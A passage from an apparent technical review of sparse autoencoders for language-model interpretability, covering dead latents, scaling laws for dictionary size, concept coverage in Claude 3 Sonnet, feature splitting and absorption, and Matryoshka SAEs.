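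The second fix, called AuxK, is an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents on what the live ones have missed. If $\mathbf{e}=\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction error, AuxK takes the $k_{\text{aux}}$ dead latents with the largest encoder values and uses them to reconstruct the error:

$$\hat{\mathbf{e}}=W_d\,\mathbf{z},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}=\|\mathbf{e}-\hat{\mathbf{e}}\|_2^2$$

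Here $\mathbf{z}$ holds the activities of the chosen dead latents. The full loss is $\mathcal{L}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$. Gao and colleagues typically set $k_{\text{aux}}=512$ and $\alpha=1/32$, and treated a latent as dead if it had not fired for 10 million tokens.

For example, suppose the error is $(0,\,1)$ and a dead latent has the direction $(0.6,\,0.8)$ and an activity of 0.5. It reconstructs $(0.3,\,0.4)$, which leaves an auxiliary loss of $0.3^2+0.6^2=0.45$, compared with 1 if its activity were 0. Training can reduce this loss further by turning the direction towards $(0,\,1)$. If the latent's activity then grows enough to enter the top $k$, the latent is no longer dead.

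AuxK resembles ghost grads but adds only about 10% to the compute, because it reuses the encoder values from the ordinary forward pass. In the GPT-2 tests, the number of dead latents rose early in training and then generally fell when the SAE used either fix or both. Of the 16 million latents in the GPT-4 dictionary, 7% were dead.

### Comparing 65% with 7%

Both laboratories used the 10-million-token definition of a dead latent, but much else differed:

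| | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 34 million | 16 million |
| Dead | 65% | 7% |
| Layer | Middle | 5/6 of the way through |
| Sparsity | ReLU with an L1 penalty | TopK |
| Training length | Set for the lowest loss at a fixed compute budget | 40 billion tokens, stopped before convergence |
| Countermeasures | Transposed initialisation | Transposed initialisation and AuxK |

We therefore can't credit AuxK with the whole difference. The tests on GPT-2 Small are better evidence because they changed the countermeasures while keeping the model and dictionary size the same. Still, the Sonnet result suggests that transposed initialisation is not enough for a very large dictionary trained with an L1 penalty.

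AuxK also acts directly on the measured quantity, the dead rate. It trains a latent once it has not fired for 10 million tokens, and a latent that fires once in that many tokens counts as alive. The dead rate can therefore be low even if many latents hardly ever fire.

The number of latents counted as dead also depends on the threshold. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives a firing rate below 0.01% as an example, but notes that the right value varies. Fewer than 300 of Sonnet's 34 million latents are active per token, so at most 3 million could fire on 0.01% of tokens or more. By that standard, at least 30 million would be dead.

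### Dead before training starts

Some latents are dead before the first training step. Simon and colleagues traced this to activations whose average is far from zero. If $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average activation and $\mathbf{w}_i$ a latent's encoder weights, its initial encoder value is

$$z_i=\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu}+\mathbf{w}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})$$

The first term is the same for every token. Suppose one coordinate of the activation is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero by about 1. A weight of −0.01 on the large coordinate lowers the encoder value by 10 on every token, so the latent never fires. With a weight of +0.01, it always fires.

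The severity of the problem depends on $\gamma=\|\boldsymbol{\mu}\|/\|\boldsymbol{\sigma}\|$, where $\boldsymbol{\sigma}$ holds the standard deviation of each coordinate. If a test uses 100,000 activations, the expected share of latents with permanently negative values is

$$\Phi(-4.26/\gamma)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is about 0.001% at $\gamma=1$, 20% at $\gamma=5$ and 39% at $\gamma=15$, and it approaches 50%. TopK adds further deaths, because the same few latents win on every token. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, $\gamma$ ranked the initial death rates well, with rank correlations of 0.82 for deaths from ReLU and 0.89 for deaths from TopK.

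The remedy is to start $\mathbf{b}_d$ at the centre of the activations. For AlphaFold3, a model of protein structure, this reduced the initial dead rate from 98% to under 5%. AuxK was much less effective when $\gamma$ was high, because it also applies ReLU and so gives no gradient to latents with negative encoder values.

Bricken et al. and Gao et al. started the offset at the centre of the data, but Anthropic's April 2024 recipe started it at zero. This may have left some latents dead in the Sonnet dictionaries, but it cannot explain why the share of dead latents rose with dictionary size. The formula for ReLU does not depend on the number of latents, and only 2% died in the smallest dictionary at the same layer.

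Simon and colleagues trained SAEs with no dead latents on every language model they tested, though their dictionaries were far smaller than Sonnet's. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports about 20% dead latents in standard ReLU SAEs with dictionaries of only 4,096. Constraining the weights during training reduced this to almost zero on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, without resampling or an auxiliary loss.

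Anthropic's January 2025 recipe adds a small penalty for latents that do not fire, which gives them a gradient even when they are inactive. It also sets the encoder offsets so that about 10,000 latents fire on each activation at the start of training. Anthropic called the penalty "extremely helpful in reducing dead features" but did not report the rate of dead latents.

### Latents that fire too rarely or too often

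*Adaptive Sparse Allocation* extends the idea of AuxK to latents that still fire but are underused, which it calls dying. It fits a curve to the firing rates of all latents, ranked from most to least frequent. A latent counts as dying if it is in the least frequent quarter and fires less than 60% as often as the curve predicts. An additional loss trains these latents before they stop firing. The paper suggests that many latents revived by earlier methods remained underused.

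At the other extreme, Gao and colleagues examined the most frequent latents in their GPT-2 Small dictionaries. Two tracked position in the text. One was active on about 40% of tokens and fired more towards the end, and the other was active on about 35% and fired more towards the beginning. A third was active on about 20% of tokens and responded most strongly to repetitive text, such as lists of dates. So frequent latents can have a clear meaning, at least when they fire strongly.

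Some latents also had a partner with almost the opposite decoder direction. The less frequent partner always seemed uninterpretable, and Gao and colleagues suspected that it only cancelled the other's mistaken activations. Such a latent fires but probably doesn't correspond to any feature of the model.

### Exhausted features or failed training

Dead latents could in principle be harmless. Bricken and colleagues wrote that, ideally, each latent would be either meaningful or completely dead. If a dictionary had more latents than the model had features, the extra latents would die, and the number still alive would indicate how many features there were.

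The high dead rates in the large dictionaries were mainly a failure of dictionary training, not a sign that the models had run out of features. For Sonnet's middle layer, the 4M dictionary had 2.7 million live latents and the 34M dictionary had 11.7 million. If the layer had run out of features at 2.7 million, the larger dictionary should not have had more. In GPT-2 Small, changing the dictionary's initialisation and loss revived most of the dead latents and improved the reconstruction, although the model was unchanged. Even in the one-layer model, larger dictionaries continued to yield rarer features.

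However, a low dead rate does not show that every live latent matches a feature. Gao and colleagues also trained TopK SAEs on random noise, which contains no features. The error still fell slowly as the dictionary grew, roughly in proportion to $n^{-0.04}$ for $n$ latents, compared with $n^{-0.26}$ for GPT-2 Small. Extra latents can therefore reduce the error even when there are no more features to find, and AuxK encourages this.

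## Dictionary size and the concepts it captures

Bricken and colleagues kept finding new features in their one-layer model as they enlarged the dictionary, up to their largest, which had 131,072 latents for 512 neurons. They had hoped that a small dictionary might cover all the features, but concluded that the layer can represent tens of thousands of them.

Some features that appeared only in larger dictionaries were very narrow. In one such dictionary, a chain of latents follows the legal phrase "FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE", which appears at the top of many open-source software files. Each latent makes the next words of the phrase more likely, and those words activate the next latent. The model seems to have memorised the phrase. Bricken and colleagues were somewhat surprised to find anything so specific in a layer of 512 neurons.

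Bricken and colleagues also came to doubt that a model has a correct number of features. If some features form continuous families, no finite list describes them uniquely. If the number is finite, a dictionary that is too small can still be useful, because its latents describe the same features more coarsely. They thought that whether the method could work on the largest models would depend on how quickly the dictionary and its training data had to grow with the model, and they called for scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many training runs and used to predict the results of larger ones.

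### How the error falls with size

The compute needed to train an SAE is roughly proportional to the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps. With a fixed amount of compute, a larger dictionary must therefore be trained for fewer steps. For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues varied both numbers and looked for the combination with the lowest loss for each amount of compute.

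The lowest loss fell approximately as a power law of compute, which means each doubling of compute reduced it by about the same fraction. The best numbers of latents and training steps also followed power laws. The best learning rate fell in a similar way, so the researchers extrapolated that trend to set learning rates for their larger runs.

These laws predict the training loss, which combines reconstruction error with the L1 penalty. Templeton and colleagues used the loss as a proxy for quality because low-loss dictionaries tended to have interpretable latents, but they had little confidence that it was the best measure.

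Gao and colleagues at OpenAI also found a power law for a fixed compute budget, but they called this approach "arguably unprincipled" for SAEs. The purpose of an SAE is to find useful latents, and a larger dictionary can lower the error more easily whether or not its latents are better. They therefore also trained SAEs until the error had almost stopped falling, and fitted a joint law for the number of latents, $n$, and the number active per token, $k$:

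$$L(n,k)=e^{\alpha+\beta_k\ln k+\beta_n\ln n+\gamma\ln k\,\ln n}+e^{\zeta+\eta\ln k}$$

$L$ is the squared error divided by the error from always predicting the average activation, so an SAE that did no better than that prediction would score 1. For GPT-4, the constants that set how the first term depends on $n$ are $\beta_n=-0.017$ and $\gamma=-0.042$, and its other constants are $\alpha=-0.50$ and $\beta_k=0.26$. The second term has $\eta=-0.085$ and $\zeta=-1.32$. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the second sets a minimum error that adding latents does not reduce.

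With $k=32$, $\ln k$ is 3.47, and the law simplifies to

$$L(n,32)\approx 1.49\,n^{-0.163}+0.199$$

| Latents | Part that shrinks with size | Floor | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2^{20}$ (about 1 million) | 0.157 | 0.199 | 0.356 |
| $2^{24}$ (about 17 million) | 0.100 | 0.199 | 0.299 |
| $2^{30}$ (about 1 billion, extrapolated) | 0.051 | 0.199 | 0.250 |

Making the dictionary 16 times larger thus reduces the total error by only about 16%. Halving the part of the error that shrinks with dictionary size would take about 71 times as many latents. More active latents also reduce the error. Because $\gamma$ and $\eta$ are both negative, increasing $k$ to 128 raises the exponent from 0.163 to 0.221 and lowers the floor to 0.177. The law applies only when $k$ is small, since reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches the width of the model.

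OpenAI's results partly show how dictionaries must grow with the model. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on a series of increasingly large models with the same architecture as GPT-4, keeping $k$ at 32. Larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and the scaling exponent was also worse, meaning that error fell more slowly as latents were added. For example, halving the part of the error that shrinks with added latents would take about 70 times as many latents at an exponent of 0.163, but about 140 times as many at 0.14. Some of this difficulty may come from keeping $k$ fixed, because a larger model may use more features at once.

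For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for the error to converge grew more slowly than the dictionary size $n$, roughly as $n^{0.65}$, so a dictionary 16 times larger needed about 6 times as many tokens. Each latent in the larger dictionary therefore fired on only about 38% as many training tokens, on average. Gao and colleagues point out that this cannot continue indefinitely, because each latent would eventually have almost no data to learn from.

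### Different laws at different layers

Gao and colleagues fitted their law at a single layer of GPT-4. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether one law could describe every layer of a model. They fitted a separate law at each layer, using 844 residual-stream SAEs from Gemma Scope that cover all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 of Gemma 2 9B.

The benefit of extra latents varied by layer, and the shape of the activations predicted this variation better than depth did. Measures of shape included intrinsic dimension (the number of independent directions in which activations vary locally) and curvature (how far they depart from a flat surface). A sparse sum of fixed directions fits a flat region well but needs many latents to follow a curved one, especially in higher dimensions. Covering a line twice as finely takes twice as many pieces, while covering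 a ten-dimensional region twice as finely takes about a thousand times as many.

Intrinsic dimension and curvature vary together in a language model, so the researchers used 150 artificial datasets to separate their effects. Intrinsic dimension determined how quickly the error fell as the dictionary grew, and curvature determined how much error remained at the largest size.

The fits for individual layers are less certain than OpenAI's. Most layers of Gemma 2 have dictionaries of only two common sizes, about 16,000 and 65,000 latents for the 2B model and about 16,000 and 131,000 for the 9B model. Two sizes are not enough to separate the exponent from the floor, so Zaher and colleagues had to assume a floor of zero at most layers and could estimate it at only six layers of each model.

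OpenAI's constants therefore probably don't apply to other layers, even of GPT-4. Earlier studies found that intrinsic dimension is highest in the middle layers of many models. Anthropic trained its Sonnet dictionaries on activations from the middle of the model, which may be harder to reconstruct than the later-layer activations used for the GPT-4 dictionary.

### Testing which concepts have a latent

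Reconstruction error does not tell a researcher which concepts a dictionary contains. Templeton and colleagues tested this directly by checking whether the Sonnet dictionaries had latents for particular cities, people and other concepts:

1. They gave Sonnet a short prompt naming the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman".
2. They took the five latents that were most active on the last token.
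3. Sonnet wrote a description of what each latent responds to, based on texts that activate it.
4. A person judged whether any description named the concept, or part of it, as the most important thing the latent responds to.

The standard was fairly strict. The description "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would not count, but "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would just qualify.

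Larger dictionaries covered more concepts, but even the largest had gaps. Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the 34M dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. Templeton and colleagues took this as a sign that Sonnet has many more features than they had found.

The test could miss a latent that was only the sixth most active or that Sonnet described badly. It also covered only the middle layer, and a borough might have a clearer feature in another layer. The 60% is therefore an estimate of what this search could find, and the dictionary may contain somewhat more.

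### The frequency rule

Whether a concept had a latent depended mainly on how often it appeared in the training text. Often-mentioned chemical elements almost always had one, while rarely mentioned elements did not. To measure this, Templeton and colleagues chose 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They preferred single-word names with few other meanings, and counted how often each word appeared in data similar to the SAE's training data. The counts contain some errors, since a search for the element lead also finds the verb "lead".

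The frequency needed for a latent was similar in all four categories. For each dictionary, a concept became more likely than not to have a latent at a frequency slightly below

$$\frac{1}{\text{number of live latents}}$$

The threshold was therefore about one occurrence in 1 million tokens for the 1M dictionary, one in 2.7 million for the 4M dictionary and one in 12 million for the 34M dictionary. When the researchers divided out the number of live latents, the results for the three dictionaries fell on nearly the same curve. Dead latents represent no concepts, so the largest dictionary covers only the concepts expected of one about a third of its size.

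In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) give a simple model that helps explain this rule. Suppose each feature is either absent or present at full strength, and feature $i$ occurs on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens. If the feature has no latent, it adds 1 to the loss whenever it occurs. If it has one, the SAE reconstructs it perfectly and incurs only a sparsity penalty of $\lambda$. The latent therefore reduces the average loss by

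$$p_i(1-\lambda)$$

A latent reduces the loss most when it represents a common feature, so the best use of $N$ latents is to give one to each of the $N$ most common features. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $1/i^{1+\alpha}$, the loss that more latents could still remove falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. This is a power law like the ones Anthropic and OpenAI measured.

Templeton and colleagues suggest that their rule may be connected to Zipf's law, a pattern in which the $N$-th most common item is about $1/N$ as frequent as the most common one. If the most common concept occurs on nearly every token, the $N$-th occurs about once in $N$ tokens. A dictionary that learns $N$ concepts in order of frequency would then stop at concepts with a frequency near $1/N$, as the Sonnet dictionaries did.

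OpenAI's exponent of 0.163 would correspond to frequencies proportional to $1/i^{1.163}$, which is close to Zipf's law. But the exponent changes with $k$, and a feature's frequency in the text doesn't depend on $k$, so the simple model must leave out something that matters in a real SAE.

The frequency rule also doesn't establish whether a concept's frequency matters in the SAE's training data or in Sonnet's. Anthropic trained the SAEs on text much like Sonnet's training data, so a concept that was rare in one was usually rare in the other. If the SAE's data are the main limit, researchers could look for a rare concept by training an SAE on text that mentions it more often. This would not help if Sonnet never learned a separate feature for the concept.

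### Many latents for one feature

A large dictionary may also use its latents less efficiently than in the simple model. Michaud and colleagues studied feature manifolds, which are features that vary continuously, such as position on a circle. When they trained ReLU SAEs on points from a circle, each latent covered a small arc, and the loss kept falling until dozens of latents shared the circle.

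Common circles and rare features therefore compete for latents. Adding a latent to a common circle improves reconstruction slightly on very many tokens, while adding one for a rare feature improves it greatly on very few. Covering the circle more finely may then reduce the SAE's average loss more than representing the rare feature would.

Suppose the loss on each manifold falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when $n$ latents cover it, and feature frequencies again follow $1/i^{1+\alpha}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents, $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, the number of features found grows only as

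$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

For instance, with $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, a dictionary ten times larger would find only about 5.4 times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features, because almost all the other latents represented the manifold.

Nobody knows whether this happens in language models, because researchers have not measured the true feature frequencies or the shapes of most manifolds. Michaud and colleagues found that when the points on their artificial manifolds also varied in strength, the SAEs did not divide the manifolds into small pieces, and the loss soon stopped falling. If features in real models vary in strength in this way, manifolds may cause little trouble.

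The Sonnet coverage study measures how common a concept must be to have its own latent. It doesn't measure how many other latents describe the same few features, so we can't conclude that the 11.7 million live latents in the largest Sonnet dictionary represent 11.7 million different features.

### The cost of finding every feature

The frequency rule suggests that a dictionary would need about 1 billion live latents before it was likely to have one specifically for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. The largest Sonnet dictionary had about one eighty-fifth as many. If 65% of the latents died, as in that dictionary, the total needed would be nearly 3 billion.

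If Sonnet's residual stream had a width of 4,096, a dictionary with even 1 billion latents would have about 8 trillion weights, compared with 175 billion in GPT-3.

The data would have to grow as well. Templeton and colleagues assume that an SAE must encounter a feature a fixed number of times to learn it, so the data needed is proportional to the number of features. If the SAE had to see the concept 1,000 times, for example, it would need 1 trillion tokens. With 85 times as many latents and 85 times as much data, training would take about 7,300 times as much compute.

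OpenAI's measurements suggest a lower figure, since $85^{0.65}$ is about 18. Total compute would then rise by a factor of about 1,500. But OpenAI measured the point at which the average error stopped falling, and very rare features contribute little to that average. Anthropic's assumption is probably the better guide for finding those features.

Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of how many features Sonnet has, and were not sure that "all the features" was the right way to think about the problem. They thought it quite likely that their dictionaries had orders of magnitude too few features, even for the middle layer. They believed that finding every feature in every layer with their method would take much more compute than training Sonnet had, and concluded that the field needed much more efficient algorithms. Bricken and colleagues had also expected to need a lot of compute, partly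 because an SAE might need a large fraction of the model's training text to learn rare features.

They suggested two directions. One was to reduce the computation in each training step with a mixture of experts, a design that divides a network into blocks and uses only some of them for each input. In an SAE with 64 equal blocks, a small router could choose one block for each activation, so the encoder would calculate only 1/64 of the latents. The SAE would still have to store all its weights, and learning rare features would still require as much text. A common feature might also need a separate copy in several blocks.

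The other direction was to learn rare features from less data. Templeton and colleagues hoped an SAE could do this by using gradients, which measure how changes in an activation affect the model's output.

A complete dictionary may not need a separate latent for every concept, because a combination of latents can also describe a concept. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which two latents could identify together, one for large cities that are not capitals and one for places in New York state. In principle, 1,000 latents for kinds of place and 1,000 for regions could distinguish up to a million combinations.

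This also weakens the conclusion from the London boroughs. Sonnet's ability to list them all shows that it has the information, but not that it has a separate feature for each one. The dictionary may still represent the missing boroughs as combinations of other latents. To detect one of them, a researcher would then have to find the right combination.

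## Feature splitting and feature families

As a dictionary grows, its latents become more specific, so there is less need to combine them to describe a concept. In feature splitting, several narrower latents replace one broader latent. This produces feature families, which are groups of latents with similar meanings and decoder directions. A larger dictionary can use its extra latents to describe known concepts in finer detail or to add concepts that a smaller dictionary lacked.

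### Splitting in the one-layer model

The clearest example of feature splitting in the one-layer study is base64, a format that encodes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary with 512 latents has one base64 latent, which seems to fire on every token of a base64 string. The dictionary with 4,096 latents has three, and the one with 16,384 has many more.

Bricken and colleagues were puzzled that each of the three latents fired on only some base64 text. They found that one fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. These two predict nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit latent gives much less weight to digits. This is probably because the tokenizer usually joins two neighbouring digits into one token, so another digit rarely follows a single-digit token.

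The third latent fires on base64 strings that encode ordinary text, a distinction the researchers had not set out to look for. They first noticed that it responds strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which encodes six spaces. They then decoded the strings that most strongly activate each latent, and only those for the third latent contained readable text.

Splitting also changes what latents predict. In the smallest dictionary, a latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose makes general words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely. In the 16,384-latent dictionary, a related latent for machine learning texts makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, and one for abstract algebra does the same for "quotient" and "subgroup".

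Bricken and colleagues linked latents across dictionaries when their activations were similar enough on the tokens where at least one fired. Latents could both split and merge from one dictionary to the next, so the links did not form a tree in which every latent descends from a single broader one.

### The conjecture of an idealised feature set

To explain splitting, Bricken and colleagues conjectured that the model has an idealised set of "true features", which a dictionary of unlimited size would return. Many of these features would lie in tight groups with similar directions. A dictionary with too few latents would represent roughly the same features less specifically, using one latent for a whole group.

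The conjecture leads to several predictions:

- A small dictionary should work as a summary of a larger one.
- Strange latents in a small dictionary should divide into sensible ones as the dictionary grows.
- Latents that look like duplicates should differ on closer inspection, as the base64 latents did.
- Splitting should stop once every true feature has a latent. Bricken and colleagues do not spell this out, but it follows if the idealised set is finite.

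Some strange latents did split as predicted. Small dictionaries contain latents that fire on every instance of a single token, such as "P" at the start of a word. These are strange because the model could learn which tokens usually follow "P" without using its MLP layer. In larger dictionaries, the researchers found that the single "P" latent had merged many latents, which fire on "P" in different contexts and have different effects on the next token.

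### Finer latents and new ones in Claude 3 Sonnet

In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco latent in the 1M dictionary, two in the 4M dictionary and eleven in the 34M dictionary, so splitting also occurs in a commercial model. The number of live latents grew about twelvefold from the smallest dictionary to the largest, roughly as fast as this family.

If every family grew at that rate, the larger dictionary would have almost no latents left for new concepts. But Templeton and colleagues also found a group of earthquake latents in the 4M and 34M dictionaries whose closest latents in the 1M dictionary seemed unrelated to earthquakes. The earthquake latents are therefore hard to explain as finer versions of a latent in the 1M dictionary.

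Both examples come from the neighbourhood of the Golden Gate Bridge latent, which the researchers chose to examine closely. The examples show that larger dictionaries contain both finer latents and new ones, but they don't show how many of each there are.

### Stitching dictionaries together

To count them, a researcher needs a test for whether a latent is new. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, proposed SAE stitching, which transfers latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one:

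1. Add one latent from the larger SAE to the smaller SAE and measure the reconstruction error.
2. If the error falls, the latent supplies information that the smaller SAE lacked. Leask and colleagues call it a novel latent.
3. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had that information and now adds it twice. This is a reconstruction latent.
4. To transfer reconstruction latents without this double counting, swap them for the similar latents in the smaller SAE.

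Testing every combination would take too much computation, so the researchers sorted latents by their decoder directions. In GPT-2 Small, they called a latent novel if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. They chose this threshold because adding latents below it tended to reduce the error.

When the dictionary grew from 768 to 1,536 latents, 657 of the larger dictionary's latents (about 43%) were novel. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest latents in the smaller dictionary have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to it. When this latent is active, squared error is 0.29 higher in the larger SAE and 0.59 higher in the smaller one than when it is inactive, so the smaller SAE reconstructs these inputs much worse.

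Leask and colleagues moved step by step from the 768-latent dictionary to one with 12,288 by adding novel latents and then swapping groups of reconstruction latents. Both changes reduced the error on average. Adding novel latents raised L0, but the swaps usually lowered it because the larger dictionary expressed the same information with fewer active latents.

The exact share of novel latents depends on the similarity threshold, and the study covers only GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. Still, it shows that smaller dictionaries can miss some information altogether, as the earthquake latents suggested for Sonnet.

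### Latents that combine several others

Some reconstruction latents closely matched several latents in the smaller dictionary, not just one. They may combine concepts that the smaller dictionary represented separately.

Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes independently. A dictionary with six latents can describe a blue square by activating "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination and activate only "blue square". The nine-latent dictionary contains no extra information about the model, but it has a lower L0. Training for sparsity therefore favours combined latents even if the model never treats the combination as a unit.

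Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a meta-SAE, an SAE whose training data are the decoder directions of another SAE. They applied it to a GPT-2 Small dictionary with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and used about four of them to rebuild each decoder direction. It split the direction of an "Einstein" latent into meta-latents for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E.

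In a test of whether these decompositions made sense, GPT-4o-mini was given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and had to pick the matching latent from five descriptions. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 randomly chosen latents, compared with 20% expected by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size trained directly on GPT-2's activations. Replacing their directions with the closest ones from such an SAE made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

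Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find canonical units, meaning a unique, complete list of atomic features (ones that cannot be divided further). They concluded that no dictionary size gives such a list, and advised researchers to try several sizes and keep the one that suits their task.

Their evidence is stronger against completeness than against atomicity. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so a large part of each direction may be specific to its latent. Bricken and colleagues' conjecture also predicts that related features have similar directions, so "Einstein" could be a feature in its own right whose direction lies near those for science and Germany. A meta-SAE would still divide it into those parts.

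### Feature absorption

Splitting is fairly harmless when the narrower latents are easy to find. For example, a Gemma Scope dictionary has separate latents for words beginning with a capital "L" and a lowercase "l", and a researcher can use both. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) described a more troublesome case in *A is for Absorption*, which they call feature absorption: a general latent remains but fails to fire where a specific latent fires instead.

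"A is for Absorption" studied the first letters of words because the correct answer is known for every word. It gave Gemma 2 2B prompts asking for a word's first letter and collected the activations at that word. As a reference, it trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples which direction in the activations indicates each letter.

One dictionary for layer 3 has a latent that seems to represent "starts with S". Its F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses, is 0.81 out of 1. The latent does not fire on "short", although the model can spell the word and a probe classifies it correctly. A latent for the word "short" fires instead.

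The decoder direction of the "short" latent has a small component in the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth the size of the main latent's. But on this word it fires about five times as strongly as the main latent, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction. Switching it off reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than switching off any other latent. Switching it off had no significant effect when the researchers first removed its component in the S direction. The model was therefore getting the first letter from the "short" latent.

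The cause is again sparsity. Let $\mathbf{s}$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $\mathbf{t}$ the direction for "short". They are at right angles, have length 1 and occur with strength 1, and "short" never occurs without "starts with S". The two latents have these weights, where $\delta$ is the degree of absorption:

| Latent | Encoder weights | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" | $\mathbf{s}-\delta\mathbf{t}$ | $\mathbf{s}$ |
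| "Short" | $\mathbf{t}$ | $\mathbf{t}+\delta\mathbf{s}$ |

On the word "short", the activation is $\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{t}$. The first latent has an activity of $1-\delta$ and the second an activity of 1, so the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{s}+(\mathbf{t}+\delta\mathbf{s})=\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{t}$$

The reconstruction is perfect for any $\delta$ between 0 and 1. The total activity is $2-\delta$, so the L1 penalty is lowest at $\delta=1$, where the "starts with S" latent no longer fires on this word. Changing $\delta$ does not affect the reconstruction or the activity on other words beginning with S.

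In this calculation, the second decoder direction can grow longer as it absorbs the first feature. If its length were fixed at 1, as in the one-layer study, full absorption would reduce the total activity from 2 to about 1.41, which is still an advantage.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model with four features and exactly four latents. The SAE learned all four features correctly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only alongside another, so giving the SAE the right number of latents is not enough to prevent it. If the general feature varied in strength, or the specific one sometimes occurred alone, absorption was often partial, and the general latent fired more weakly than it should have.

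To measure absorption in language models, the researchers looked at words that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the letter's main latents fired. They counted a word only if a single other latent had by far the largest effect on the answer and pointed partly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of words counted this way divided by the number the probe classified correctly. This rate probably underestimates absorption, because it misses partial absorption and absorption by several latents at once.

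"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every language-model SAE it tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It affected L1, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, and was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Adjusting L0 did not solve the problem, because first-letter latents in very sparse dictionaries missed many words that start with their letter, while those in less sparse ones fired on words that start with other letters.

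First letters may be unusually prone to absorption, because every common word can have its own latent. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, by which point attention has moved the letter information to another token. It has still become a common benchmark. *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes another hierarchical design, uses the same first-letter task.

### Finer coverage of continuous features

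In the model of Michaud and colleagues, extra latents go mostly to continuous features if $\beta < \alpha$. Here $\beta$ measures how quickly extra latents reduce the loss on one continuous feature, and $\alpha$ measures how quickly features become rarer when ranked from most to least common.

Michaud and colleagues measured $\beta$ only for artificial shapes. For points on the surfaces of spheres with six to eight dimensions, $\beta$ was about 0.05, and there was still room for improvement at 10,000 latents. Borrowing the exponents from scaling laws for language models gives a rough estimate for $\alpha$ of 0.07 or 0.34. With these values, most extra latents would go to continuous features, but Michaud and colleagues call this estimate "highly speculative".

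When the points also varied in strength, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension. Each axis needs one latent for each direction because a latent's activity cannot be negative. A feature with eight dimensions would then take about 16 latents.

A real dictionary with very fine coverage should have many latents with almost identical decoder directions. Michaud and colleagues looked for such latents in Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and found few. Some dictionaries had 10 to 100 latents with a neighbour at a cosine similarity above 0.97. In the one they examined further, all of these neighbours were dead. Many of the latents that did fire responded to single digits or letters, which the researchers could not firmly explain.

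This makes extreme duplication unlikely in those dictionaries. Latents could still cover a feature more coarsely, especially one with many dimensions, where even thousands of latents could remain some distance apart.

### How Matryoshka dictionaries work

Absorption occurs because an ordinary SAE loses nothing when a specific latent takes over from a general one. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the loss to make this costly. A Matryoshka SAE contains several dictionaries nested inside one another, like the Russian dolls it is named after. The version for Gemma 2 2B works as follows:

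1. Put all 65,536 latents in a fixed order and choose five cut-offs, at 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.
2. Encode the activation once, using BatchTopK to select which latents are active.
3. Reconstruct the activation using only the active latents among the first 2,048.
4. Repeat this with the first 6,144, and so on, until the last reconstruction uses the whole dictionary.
5. Add the squared errors of all five reconstructions and train the SAE to reduce the total.

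If $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{m}\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m\|_2^2+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is OpenAI's auxiliary loss for dead latents, and $\alpha$ is its weight. The first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct the activation by themselves, which favours general features that occur often. Later latents can represent details.

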